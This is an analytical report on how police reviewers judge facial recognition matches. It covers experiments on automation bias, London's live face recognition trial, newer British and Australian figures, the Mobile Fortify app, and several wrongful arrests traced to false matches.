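A police reviewer usually sees more than "same" or "different". The screen may show each candidate's score and sometimes their history. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) tested the effects of both on 149 online participants who played the part of facial examiners. In each of two tasks, participants compared a security camera image from a real investigation with three candidates, then named one as the culprit or chose "none of them". The researchers had found the candidates through online image searches and presumed them all innocent, so "none of them" was the right answer.

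In the first task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the culprit, with average similarity ratings of 4.21, 3.58 and 3.20 respectively on a seven-point scale. But the scores did not affect whom they picked. Of the 110 people who chose a candidate, 34.5 per cent picked the one with 98, 31.8 per cent the one with 90 and 33.6 per cent the one with 84. All three scores were high, so a list with one score far above the rest might have had a stronger effect. It is at least as worrying that about three-quarters of participants picked someone when the culprit was not on the list.

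In the second task, one candidate had past convictions for similar crimes, another had been in prison when the crime took place, and a third had served in the Coast Guard. These details were random too. Participants most often misidentified the one with the convictions. Stewart and Kukucka treat all the details as irrelevant. They are irrelevant to whether two faces match, but the final question was who had committed the crime, and a man in prison at the time has a good alibi. Some participants may have reasoned sensibly about guilt without seeing the faces any differently. Consistent with this, the effect on similarity ratings in this task was weak and just short of statistical significance.

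Background information can still do harm. If a reviewer lets a criminal record influence a face comparison, the investigator who receives the result may count the record twice, once directly and once as part of the reported match. That supports the NYPD's decision to move the background check from the reviewer to the detective.

Most participants also did badly on a test of whether they had taken in the details. Only 21 of the 149 made no more than one mistake on its six statements. More attentive reviewers might respond more strongly to a score or a record, or be better at ignoring it.

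Hiding the score is an obvious remedy, and some fingerprint examiners have proposed shuffling the candidate list as well. The evidence on faces is mixed. When Mueller and colleagues gave participants a real system's output, showing the similarity score or only the decision made no difference to accuracy, though it affected how readily people answered "same". Hiding only the score still lets the reviewer see the system's answer, which is the main influence. Shuffling also hides which candidate the software ranked highest. But the right person is usually near the top, and if a long list is shuffled, a tired reviewer might not reach them.

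### Recording an answer first

Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the software's. Hua and colleagues used this sequence with 129 online participants and 78 pairs of faces. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants recorded an answer and how sure they were, saw the answer of a simulated system that they knew to be right 92.3 per cent of the time, and then gave a final answer.

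Accuracy rose from 65.3 per cent on the first answer to 78.9 per cent on the last, again well below the software alone. On the pairs that the software got wrong, people's accuracy fell by about 31 per cent of its starting value when they had seen the faces for 10 seconds, and by about 45 per cent after the shorter times. That difference was not statistically significant, but the software made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of viewing time on how often people accept the software's errors. Participants did change their answers more often when they had less time.

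People were more likely to switch to the software's answer when they were unsure of their own. They switched on about a third of the pairs where they had first guessed, and on 7 per cent of those where they had been "definitely" sure. These rates were nearly the same whether the software was right or wrong. They are only a rough guide to whether people could tell when the software was wrong, because they include pairs on which the person already agreed with it.

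So recording an answer first does not stop people from abandoning it. This experiment could not show whether it makes them do so less often, because nobody saw the software's answer from the start. Participants also couldn't look at the faces again before giving their final answer, whereas most reviewers could. Even if the first answer has no effect on the second, recording it is useful because it shows an agency how often reviewers change their minds and lets a supervisor look more closely at cases where the reviewer and the software originally disagreed.

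### Averaging independent judgments

A fixed rule can also combine the reviewer's first answer with the software's score, without asking the reviewer to reconsider. Neither judgment can then influence the other. Edakoth and colleagues distinguish this arrangement, called pooling or fusion, from the usual sequential review, in which the person must wait for the software's decision and then review it. The person has the last word in sequential review but may have been swayed by the software's decision.

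Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, studied when fusion works. They took existing ratings of 84 pairs of faces by 73 people: 27 forensic examiners, 32 students and 14 others who had attended a professional meeting on facial identification. People had rated each pair from 1 (sure it is the same person) to 5 (sure it is not). The software measured the distance *s* between the two faces' templates, and the researchers converted this to the same scale:

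converted score = 1 + 4 × (*s* − *L*) / (*H* − *L*)

Here *L* and *H* are the smallest and largest distances in the test. If distances ran from 20 to 120, a pair at 45 would get a converted score of 2. If a person had rated that pair 4, the fused rating would be the average, 3. This average includes the person's full doubt because they rated the pair without knowing that the software disagreed.

The software's accuracy, measured as area under the curve, was 94.7 per cent. Averaging its scores with one person's ratings at a time gave a mean accuracy of 96.2 per cent, but about a quarter of these pairings did worse than the software alone, and the worst scored 87.4 per cent.

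The smaller the gap in accuracy between the person and the software, the more they gained from averaging their judgements (correlation −0.90). A person could score up to about 9 percentage points below the software and still improve the result. People who scored lower than that usually made it worse, as one would expect when a simple average gives both judgements equal weight. When the researchers combined the software only with people within that range and otherwise used the software alone, the mean rose to 96.9 per cent and no result fell below the software's own.

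A second test, with 20 harder pairs and 184 people, shows more clearly that adding a human can reduce accuracy. The software alone scored 95.8 per cent. Averaging its answers with everyone's reduced the mean to 94.4 per cent, while averaging them only with those of people close enough in accuracy raised the mean to 97.5. This time people could score almost 19 points below the software and still help, so an agency could not copy the 9-point limit and would have to find its own. Phillips and colleagues also chose each limit with the same data they used to measure its benefit, which probably makes selective fusion look somewhat better than it would on new faces.

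Selective fusion could not serve as a safeguard where the law requires human confirmation, because it replaces the weakest reviewers with the software and so leaves some decisions with no human involved. The agency could instead give those reviewers' cases to better ones.

The second obstacle is that these tests used a balanced mix of pairs, while a reviewer of search results sees only pairs that the software has scored highly. Among those, the score is little help in separating true matches from false ones, so averaging it with the reviewer's judgment may hardly improve on that judgment alone. Barragan and colleagues suspect that the gains in earlier fusion research came mostly from people recognising true matches that the software had missed. If they are right, fusion would help travellers wrongly rejected at a gate more than suspects wrongly named by a search.

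### Choosing reviewers by ability or background

Some people work well with the software. In the experiment by Carragher and colleagues, 74 of the 160 participants equalled or beat its 95 per cent accuracy when they had its help, and 15 got every pair right. Those 74 had averaged 85.7 per cent unaided, compared with 79.2 per cent for the rest, so selecting able reviewers should help. But the very best are hard to identify from one short test, since the three people who had been perfect unaided all made mistakes in the assisted half.

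Skill at recognising faces also does not seem to protect people from being swayed. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, participants learned what a fictional super-recogniser had decided before making their own identifications. They were more accurate when that decision was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the more skilled participants were influenced as much as the others. An agency that recruits strong reviewers should expect better judgments, but it still has reason to hide the earlier answer from them.

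A more contentious idea is to match reviewers to faces by race, since people have more difficulty with faces from less familiar groups. In *Inclusive Portraits*, Flores-Saviaga, Curtis and Savage (2023) recruited 160 online workers who described themselves as Black, Asian, white or Indian. Half judged 32 pairs of faces spread evenly across the four groups, and half judged only pairs from their own group.

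| Workers | Median accuracy, mixed faces | Median accuracy, own group only |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 75.0% | 81.3% |
| Asian | 71.9% | 81.3% |
| White | 65.6% | 68.8% |
| Indian | 68.8% | 84.4% |

The paper reports significant gains for every group except white workers. However, the two halves judged different faces. If the Indian pairs were easier than the average pair, Indian workers who saw only those would score higher even without any advantage in judging their own group. Each cell also had only 20 workers, and none of the gains would remain significant after a strict correction for four tests. A better test would compare how workers from different groups judge the same pairs. Flores-Saviaga and colleagues acknowledge that sorting staff by race raises ethical and privacy problems. The evidence so far also seems too weak to justify it.

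### Professionals and real cases

Most of these participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and a police force could reasonably object that its reviewers are trained and know that a mistake could put someone in jail. The best evidence against this objection comes from working fingerprint examiners, who were swayed despite their expertise, although comparing fingerprints is a different skill. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of real database searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. In another study, fingerprint examiners changed 17 per cent of their own earlier judgments after being told that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

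Facial examiners might still do better than volunteers, because they have more time and are more accurate to begin with. People in Hua and colleagues' experiment also rarely changed an answer they were sure of. Phillips and colleagues found that the rule about similar accuracy applied to examiners as well as students, but those examiners never saw the software's answer, so the result doesn't show how much that answer would have swayed them.

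The experiments with random labels show that a machine's answer can change a person's judgment of the same two faces, but they do not measure how many extra false matches an agency's own reviewers accept as a result. The laboratory figure may be too low, because trust depends on experience. When the labels were right only half the time, the share of participants who said they would trust the algorithm fell from 69 per cent to 53 per cent or less, even though nobody told them which answers were wrong. When the simulated system was right 95 per cent of the time, nearly half of those who had doubted it at first came to think it had helped them. Software in actual use is more like the second case, and a reviewer who has seen it be right for months may question it less.

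The figure could also be too high, since a real reviewer can ask for another image or leave a doubtful case unresolved. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Samadi and colleagues argue in *A Human in the Loop is Not Enough* that face recognition with human oversight needs far more experiments on people, but warn that such experiments are hard to run and interpret. If a police force ran one, removing the score would not hide the software's answer, because reviewers know that the software chose every face on a candidate list. The force would have to mix in pairs that the software had not linked, without telling reviewers which pairs those were.

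## Human review observed in working systems

In most experiments, people compare faces on a screen and their decisions have no consequences, but a police officer reviewing a live alert has to decide while the person in the picture walks away. Researchers from the University of Essex watched London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) do this between June 2018 and February 2019. Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019) describes most of what they saw, alert by alert.

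### Live face recognition in London

The Met's cameras scanned passers-by, and software compared each face with a watchlist of mostly wanted people. If the similarity score reached 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, officers in a control room received an alert with the two images. They had to decide "on the balance of probability" whether both showed the same person. If they thought so, they radioed a description to a nearby team, who stopped the person and asked for proof of identity. If the person had none, the team could use a mobile fingerprint scanner.

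This identity check showed whether the officers had been right about the people they stopped, which makes the trial unusually informative. The researchers attended the last six of the Met's ten test deployments from start to finish. They sat in the control room, talked to the teams on the street, and went to briefings and debriefings. They excluded four alerts from their analysis, three because the street teams were not yet in place and one because it repeated an earlier match.

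| Deployment | Alerts | Rejected by officers | Person lost in the crowd | Wrong person stopped | Right person stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, first | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, first | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, second | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, first | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, second | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

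Officers judged 26 of the 42 alerts credible and stopped 22 people, eight of whom were correctly matched to the watchlist. In *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, Thompson (2019) reports that the Met attacked the findings and that the system was 81 per cent inaccurate. That figure goes beyond what the researchers established. It counts 34 matches as wrong, but identity checks proved only 14 of them wrong and nobody checked the other 20.

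If officers had applied their standard correctly, each match they accepted would have been more likely right than wrong, but only eight of the 22 stops (36 per cent) found the right person. With so few stops, bad luck could explain this, since eight or fewer correct stops would happen about one time in seven if each accepted match had an even chance of being right. But the researchers also saw officers depart from the standard. At the last deployment, for example, the practice was to stop a person even when officers in the van disagreed about the match. Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene".

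The officers also seem to have accepted a larger share of false matches than laboratory volunteers do. They accepted 14 false matches and rejected 16 matches. If all 16 were false, the officers accepted 47 per cent of the false matches, and if some were true, the share was higher. The untrained volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues accepted 21 per cent of the hardest false matches. But the volunteers had clear photographs and no time limit, so the officers were not necessarily worse at comparing faces. Some of the officers' rejections took little skill, because the software had matched people of different sexes in two cases and people of different ethnicities in another.

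### Seconds to decide

At Stratford, the officers who made the stops stood beneath the cameras or a few metres behind them. A matched person reached the officers within seconds of the alert, so the control room had almost no time to compare the images. Placing the officers further away would have given the control room more time but made it easier to lose the person in the crowd.

Faulty equipment reduced the time further. During the first Soho deployment, neither the radio nor the tablets worked when an alert came in, so an officer left the van and went after the matched person. It was a false match. A later review found important differences between the two images, which the officer might also have noticed if he had had as much time to look.

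Control room officers sometimes radioed a description to the street team before deciding whether the match was correct. This may have been sensible, since the team could start looking for the person while the control room continued to compare the images. The description was apparently meant to start a search, but in practice it worked as an order to make a stop. The street team tried to stop the person each time, even when the control room later rejected the match.

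Officers became more sceptical as the trial went on. They accepted the first seven usable alerts, and six of those were wrong. They first rejected a match midway through the third observed deployment, when the software linked a passer-by to a much older woman. From then on, they rejected 16 of 35 alerts, and seven of their 15 stops found the right person. They may have learned from their mistakes, but changes in watchlists, locations and equipment over the same period could also explain the shift.

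Early briefings may have contributed to the initial trust. Officers heard that human judgement was critical, but in one briefing they also heard that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded". Fussey and Murray saw less of this overconfidence later. They also report that the Met assigned some super-recognisers to the trial but used them mainly on the street. Super-recognisers do well in laboratory tests, so the control room might have been a better place for them.

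Biometric Update's *Cops made poor training wheels for AI in UK face biometrics trials* summarises an academic study of two British trials, which found that officers were also more likely to believe an alert with a high score. Trusting high scores would have been reasonable in London. Of the seven usable alerts in Soho and Romford that scored above 0.60, six proved correct, and officers rejected the other without checking it. All nine wrong stops at those deployments came from alerts that scored 0.60 or less.

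A threshold just above 0.60 would therefore have prevented all nine, but it would also have excluded two of the eight correct matches. This threshold is chosen with hindsight, and 37 alerts are too few to set one for other deployments. Still, on these alerts the score separated correct matches from wrong ones better than the officers did.

### A second check that led to more stops

At the second Romford deployment, street officers extensively used handheld devices that received each alert at the same time as the control room. The Met intended the devices partly as a second check. An officer could compare the watchlist image with the person in front of them and call off the stop if the two did not match.

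The street officers never called off a stop that the control room wanted. But at least five times they themselves decided to stop someone, mostly while the control room was still deliberating. Two of these people were on the watchlist and three were not. One of the three was a 14-year-old schoolboy, whom plain-clothes officers led by the wrists into a side street. The control room later judged his match not credible.

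The EU's two-person rule requires both reviewers to confirm a match, whereas in Romford either reviewer could cause a stop. If both had to agree, the two independent reviewers from the earlier worked example would accept 4 per cent of false matches and 45 per cent of true ones. If either could approve a match, they would accept 36 per cent of false matches, nearly twice as many as a single reviewer, and 89 per cent of true ones. In some searches a force might tolerate more false matches to find more true ones, but the Met introduced its second reviewers as an extra safeguard.

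The handheld devices displayed a ranked list of possible matches without applying the 0.55 threshold, so the list included some matches below it. The street officers were effectively reviewing candidate lists in a public place, often with less time than the control room had.

Their decisions were still right about as often as the control room's. Two of their five stops found the right person, compared with six of the 17 stops that the control room initiated. The control room had rejected one of those two people. In Soho, officers in the van also nearly rejected a correct match because the two faces looked so different in age, but a colleague had already run out and stopped the person, who turned out to be the only confirmed match of the day. Longer deliberation can lead reviewers to reject a true match as well as a false one.

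### Why most mistakes leave no trace

Those two true matches became known only because an officer acted without waiting for the control room. Officers ordinarily let a person go after rejecting the match, and nobody finds out who the person was.

| What happened | Does anyone learn who the person was? | Number in London |
|---|---|---|
| Officers accepted the match and stopped the person | Usually, from the identity check | 22 |
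| Officers accepted the match but lost the person | No | 4 |
| Officers rejected the match | No | 16 |
| The software missed someone on the watchlist | No | Unknown |

An observer can record each decision without knowing whether it was right. Based on the London figures, the officers accepted somewhere between 33 and 100 per cent of true matches, excluding the four people they lost. The rate would be 33 per cent if all 16 rejected matches were true, and the officers would then have done better to accept every match. It is very unlikely that all 16 were true, since three of the alerts matched people of different sexes or ethnicities, but the identity checks cannot rule out several mistaken rejections.

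The same problem affects searches after the event, where even an accepted match may go unchecked for months. A detective who receives a wrong name may drop the lead when it produces nothing, without establishing that the reviewer made a mistake. If the reviewer rejects the right name, the detective has no lead to follow up.

Radiya-Dixit (2022), in *A Sociotechnical Audit*, separates two easily confused measures. The first is the share of all the software's matches that someone has confirmed as correct, which was 8 out of 42 in London (19 per cent). The second, which she calls "officer precision", is the share of checked matches that were correct, which was 8 out of 22 (36 per cent). The difference between the two does not measure how much the officers improved on the software, because the first counts every unchecked match as wrong.

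Neither measure includes people the software missed. Radiya-Dixit points out that a force can count those people only if it adds people whose identities it knows to the watchlist and has them walk past the cameras. To measure the reviewers' misses, the force would also need to record what officers decided about each resulting alert.

An audit conducted at the University of Cambridge applied a checklist of ethical and legal standards to three British deployments: the London trials, South Wales Police's live trials from 2017 to 2019, and the same force's trial of a phone app in 2021 and 2022. All three failed to meet the minimum standards, and none ensured a reliable "human in the loop". The audit examines how police organise and govern their use of the technology, including whether outsiders can hold them to account. It does not test how well officers compare faces, so a force with excellent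 reviewers could still fail it, and a force could improve its procedures while still employing poor reviewers.

Confirming someone's identity does not always settle whether a stop was justified. In Romford, the software and the officers correctly identified someone, but the watchlist was out of date. The courts had already dealt with the case, and the officers let the person go. In Soho, officers stopped someone after a false match, then made an arrest because the person was wanted for a different offence. A force that judged its reviewers by arrests would rate the mistaken identification above the correct one.

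### Newer figures from Britain and Australia

Governments nonetheless tend to publicise arrests. According to *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, a Eurasia Review opinion article that cites the Home Office, live face recognition helped the Met find people in cases associated with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. Police also run more than 25,000 searches a month on the UK's national police database. These figures show how widely British police now use the technology, but not how many matches officers rejected or wrongly accepted.

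The Home Office has also published records of its own trials for immigration enforcement at Holyhead, a port in Wales. IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* reports that cameras there recorded 10,264 faces and produced two positive alerts, both in November 2025. The records list four interventions, so at least two did not follow from a positive alert recorded there. Two alerts are far too few to assess how well the reviewers performed.

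In November 2026, the Home Office proposed an independent watchdog for police use of automated identification, with powers that could lead to a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The Home Office also wants independent tests of police technology for bias by age, sex or race. These tests would be useful, but they would not show how often officers accept the software's mistakes.

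Western Australia has published more detailed results. Its police ran live face recognition at 43 locations between 22 June and 31 October 2026. Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* gives an early count, Eurasia Review gives interim figures, and the Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final totals.

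| Count | Faces scanned | Alerts | Incorrect alerts | Incorrect share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Not given | 33 | 2 | 6.1% |
| Interim | More than 905,000 | 209 | 8 | 3.8% |
| Final | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 3.1% |

The Western Australian force reports its errors as 0.00065 per cent of all faces scanned. Errors were also a far smaller share of alerts than in London, where officers found they had the wrong person in 14 of 22 stops. The conservative threshold the force says it uses and improvements in software since 2019 may explain some of the difference, but so may the different watchlists, camera positions and images. Both the Australian figures and the evaluation of the trial come from the force itself.

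The page describes officers assessing each alert and then approaching the person to verify it, but it does not give the number of alerts that officers rejected after looking at the images. The published totals would be the same whether officers rejected all nine incorrect alerts on the screen or approached all nine people before discovering the mistake, so review may have prevented every wrong approach or none.

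Officers also had little chance to learn what a false match looks like. The trial averaged about three alerts per deployment and one incorrect alert in every 11 deployments, so an officer who approved every alert would have been right 97 per cent of the time. People miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare, so a low number of false alerts may partly hide weaker review.

The force cannot check afterwards whether the software missed anyone, because it immediately deletes the data on people who do not trigger an alert. This protects the privacy of more than a million passers-by, and keeping their facial data just to audit the software would be hard to justify. The force could estimate how often the software misses people by putting volunteers on a test watchlist, without storing anyone else's data.

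### Mobile Fortify

A phone app called Mobile Fortify lets US immigration officers identify people on the street. An officer photographs someone's face, and the app searches government records for a name and immigration status. The officer may then have to decide at once whether to detain the person. The same officer can therefore investigate, review the app's result and make the decision.

Human review is particularly weak here because the agency gives the result so much authority. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has told lawmakers that the app provides a "definitive" determination of immigration status and should be trusted over a birth certificate, according to 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. An officer who takes this view has no reason to reconsider a match when the person produces evidence against it. Under this position, deferring to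 the app would be following instructions, whereas researchers usually treat automation bias as a mistake reviewers make despite their instructions.

ICE has a point about the limits of a birth certificate, which carries no photograph and so cannot prove that the person holding it is the person it names. A face match can help with that. But a conflict between the two is a reason to look for further evidence, such as fingerprints or another identity document. If an American citizen's photograph is not in the records, any name the app returns is wrong, and the birth certificate may be the first sign of the error.

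A correct match would not establish the person's immigration status either, because the status comes from the record attached to the photograph, and that record may be out of date, as the watchlist was in Romford. An officer cannot detect this kind of error by comparing the faces, however carefully.

Testimony from an official at Customs and Border Protection, another US immigration agency, shows that the app's results are not definitive. 404 Media reports that when officers scanned the face of a woman they had detained during an immigration raid in Oregon, the app returned two different names, both wrong. This single incident does not show how often the app makes mistakes.

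The error was also unusually easy to detect. The app returned two different names for the same woman, so the officers had reason to doubt it even before they knew who she was. If they had scanned her only once, they would have had one wrong name and no warning. Repeating a scan takes little effort, but it would not help if the woman closely resembled somebody in the records and the app returned the same wrong name each time.

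Many more officers may soon face decisions of this kind. ICE plans to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that checks immigration status from a face (Cox, 2026, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*). Some local police already have access to one (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*). These officers may have less experience with immigration records than federal agents, which would make it harder for them to recognise a doubtful result.

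### The Illinois and Chicago lawsuit

The state of Illinois and the city of Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security, which includes both immigration agencies, on 12 January 2026. The suit challenged a wide range of tactics in the Chicago area, including warrantless arrests, tear gas and the use of the Mobile Fortify app. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*, Illinois argued that the app had erased the line between questioning people, identifying them and taking enforcement action. The state also alleged that the department keeps all the biometric data the app collects for 15 years, including data from US citizens.

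Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the suit on 30 November 2026. She held that Illinois and Chicago lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, because they sought an order against future conduct without showing that the harm was continuing or about to recur. Federal enforcement had largely moved to Minnesota by the time they sued. Bott (2026), in *Judge Axes Illinois' Challenge To Immigration Crackdown*, reports that Ellis considered the threat of future misconduct too speculative.

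The ruling did not decide whether the agents' tactics were lawful, according to *伊州與芝城提告移民執法過當案 遭駁回*, an article in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. The claims about Mobile Fortify therefore remain allegations that the court has neither accepted nor rejected. Illinois and Chicago have until 1 February 2027 to file an amended complaint. The Oregon testimony is not a court finding either, but it comes from a government official describing a particular incident.

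Illinois and Chicago had also asked the court to require agents to record their grounds for questioning people about immigration status and for arresting them without a warrant. A supervisor could use such records to identify arrests based only on the app's match, though the records would not reveal every false match.

### When an agency does not track its searches

An agency can't check its reviewers' work unless it knows they are using face recognition. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reported that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, had used outside face recognition systems between April 2018 and March 2020. The IRS had no mechanism for tracking which systems they used. Biometric Update's *IRS buys Clearview access in facial recognition reversal* covers later events.

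In December 2022 the IRS introduced a rule that a director must approve each use of an outside system and keep a record of the authorisation for auditors. The GAO marked its recommendation on tracking these uses as implemented and closed it. It had also recommended that the agency assess the accuracy and privacy risks of outside systems. In May 2024, IRS officials told the GAO that investigators had not used any since the rule began and that there were no plans to. The GAO then closed that recommendation too, as no longer valid.

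In March 2026, IRS criminal investigators bought a $63,000 subscription to Clearview AI, a commercial face search service. Within months, IRS staff assigned to an FBI-led operation were using face recognition in investigations connected to immigration protests. The records Biometric Update reviewed do not show which system the staff used.

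## Wrongful arrests and what the people involved checked

Wrongful arrests are one of the few ways outsiders learn both that a match was false and what police did before acting on it. The accused person proves they were somewhere else, and a lawyer or reporter then obtains the emails, photographs and warrant applications. Much of this evidence comes from the accused person's side, and courts have tested little of it. But it can show what happens after a reviewer accepts a false match, which the experiments cannot.

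### Six arrests compared

The table compares six arrests that American police made between 2020 and 2026. The details of Robert Dillon's case come from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit that the ACLU, a civil liberties group, brought on his behalf against police in the Jacksonville area of Florida. Inquest's *Tech Won't Fix Eyewitness Identification* describes Porcha Woodruff's arrest, and the National Academies summarise Robert Williams's arrest.

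Much less is public about Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident whom police arrested in 2021 at the request of a Maryland force. Guessing Headlights' *Florida Man Wrongfully Arrested After Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Him*, a weak secondary source, mentions what appears to be her case. In that account, an unknown website user ran the search and the woman spent six months in jail.

| Person | The match and who reviewed it | What else police did | Evidence against the match | Time in custody | Losses and outcome |
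|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | A reviewer picked the ninth of 243 candidates for a watch thief on film | Photo line-up | A detective later decided he was not the man on film | About 30 hours | Left on bond; Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 |
| Kimberlee Williams, Maryland warrant, 2021 | Apparently an unknown website user; no reviewer on record | Some form of visual identification | She lived in Oklahoma | Apparently six months | ACLU demanded an apology in 2026 |
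| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | An analyst searched petrol station footage for a detective | Photo line-up with the victim | She was eight months pregnant and the suspect was not | 11 hours | Contractions in jail; $100,000 bond; case dismissed a month later |
| Robert Dillon, Jacksonville Beach, 2024 | A sergeant reported a "93% match" and the investigating officer agreed | Photo line-up, phone call, number plate search | Home 300 miles away, a facial scar, no trace of his vehicles | Overnight | Legal fees, a month's income; charges dropped; lawsuit continuing |
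| Angela Lipps, Fargo, 2025 | An investigator in West Fargo found her and a Fargo detective accepted the lead | Comparison with her licence and social media photographs | Bank records; alleged differences in face, build and tattoos | 163 days, some perhaps for another matter | Home, car and dog; charges dismissed; $10 million lawsuit |
| Jalil Richardson, Jacksonville, 2026 | Sheriff's investigators, reportedly with an "85% match" | Photo line-up | Time cards from his job 400 miles away | 86 days | Job, house, custody of two children; charges dropped |

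How long each person spent in custody seems to have depended more on where police arrested them than on how poor the comparison was. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams and Woodruff near their homes and released them within a day and a half. The three longest detentions all began with an arrest in one state on another state's warrant. The accused then waited for extradition, far from the officers and prosecutors who could drop the case. Dillon was in the same state as the investigation and posted bond the next day, but the local deputy who arrested him told him "It's all Jacksonville" and could do nothing about the mistake.

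A mistaken street stop can end sooner, because the officer can check the person's identity on the spot. In February 2024, live facial recognition cameras in London wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge station. Officers detained him and asked for his fingerprints, but let him go within about half an hour, after he showed them identification.

Most of the contrary evidence in the table required no skill at comparing faces. An employer's time cards and bank records are ordinary documents, and anyone who met Woodruff could see that she was pregnant. Lawyers for Lipps and Richardson produced the decisive records only after their clients had gone to jail. Police normally need legal authority to obtain bank records, but not to phone someone and ask where they had been.

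### Angela Lipps and the two police departments

In Lipps's case, two neighbouring police departments had the same lead and treated it differently. In April and May 2025, a woman used fake identity cards to withdraw money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that an investigator in West Fargo ran the photograph on one of the cards through facial-recognition software, which returned a social media photograph of Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. The software, Clearview AI, searches billions of photographs from the internet.

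West Fargo police told CNN they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone (Sottile, 2026, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes*). They passed the lead to Fargo police. According to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, a detective there compared it with Lipps's driving licence and social media photographs and sought charges. Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, said his officers had also taken steps "independent of AI", but Sottile could not establish what other evidence linked Lipps to the crimes.

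West Fargo had searched the photograph on a fake card, but the Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that the search had also included the bank's surveillance photographs. In FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*, Zibolski explains that the photograph on a fake card may not show the person using it. Even a perfect comparison by the software and both departments could have identified only the person in the card's photograph. To connect Lipps with the withdrawals, somebody still had to compare her with the woman at the bank. Lipps alleges that their faces, builds and tattoos were different.

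This case gives some support to human review and also shows how it fails. The West Fargo investigator knew what the search had covered and, according to Lipps's lawsuit, declined to seek a warrant. Fargo's detective knew less about the same result but gave it more weight.

News reports put Lipps's time in jail at four, five or six months, and the Biometric Update article uses all three figures. Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026) gives the exact dates, which came from Fargo police. Police in Tennessee arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025, and she was in the Cass County Jail in North Dakota from 30 October to 24 December. That makes 108 days in Tennessee and 55 in North Dakota, a total of 163 days, or a little over five months.

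It is less clear how many of those days the false match caused. According to FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, Fargo's assistant chief said that Tennessee police had arrested Lipps for a probation violation, and that he did not know whether the violation or the extradition explained the delay there. However, a North Dakota judge had signed a warrant two weeks before the arrest, and Lipps's lawyers told Sottile they had seen an email sent on the day of the arrest informing North Dakota officials of it.

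The 55 days in North Dakota are easier to attribute to the fraud case. Fargo police say they did not learn that Lipps was in custody until 5 December, when she had been in the county jail for five weeks. Her lawyer gave them her alibi a week later. Her bank records showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee while someone was withdrawing money in Fargo. The case was dismissed on 23 December, but prosecutors can still charge her again if they find new evidence.

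### Jalil Richardson's arrest, step by step

Richardson's case began on 2 April 2025, when a man paid $30,000 for a car in a supermarket car park in Jacksonville, Florida, according to Atlanta Black Star. The seller showed him a fake Georgia identity card. When the buyer tried to register the car, he found out that it was stolen and went to the police.

Investigators at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran surveillance footage from the car park through face recognition software, which returned Richardson, from Charlotte, North Carolina. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that the software rated him an 85 per cent match. That figure originally comes from his wife, Jasmine Jackson, who recalls in Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom* that an officer told her he had charged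 Richardson because of it. If the officer relied on the figure, he probably mistook a similarity score for a probability. The sheriff's office could not immediately tell the station what score it considers reliable.

Investigators then put Richardson's photograph in a line-up and showed it to the buyer, who picked him, and to the buyer's brother. Unlike some witnesses in these cases, the buyer had met the seller face to face. Nobody contacted Richardson, who says in Action News Jax's *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest* that "there was no proper investigation done to even reach out to me".

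He found out about the warrant after calling the police to his house in Charlotte about an unrelated disturbance. The officers discovered that Jacksonville wanted him and arrested him. He spent 33 days in a local jail before his extradition to Florida. *Reason* counts a further 53 days there, for a total of 86, while Richardson remembers the time in Florida as "another 50".

Richardson's lawyer eventually produced time cards showing he was at work, nearly 400 miles away, when the seller met the buyer. In May 2026, prosecutors dropped the charges, which included grand theft and dealing in stolen property. Richardson told Action News Jax that he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children because of the case. Jackson said the family was homeless and had lost its car.

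His home address was an obvious reason to ask where he had been on 2 April, and his employer's time cards recorded the answer. An investigator could have asked this without deciding whether the faces matched. The address alone did not prove his innocence, because someone who sells stolen cars may well travel.

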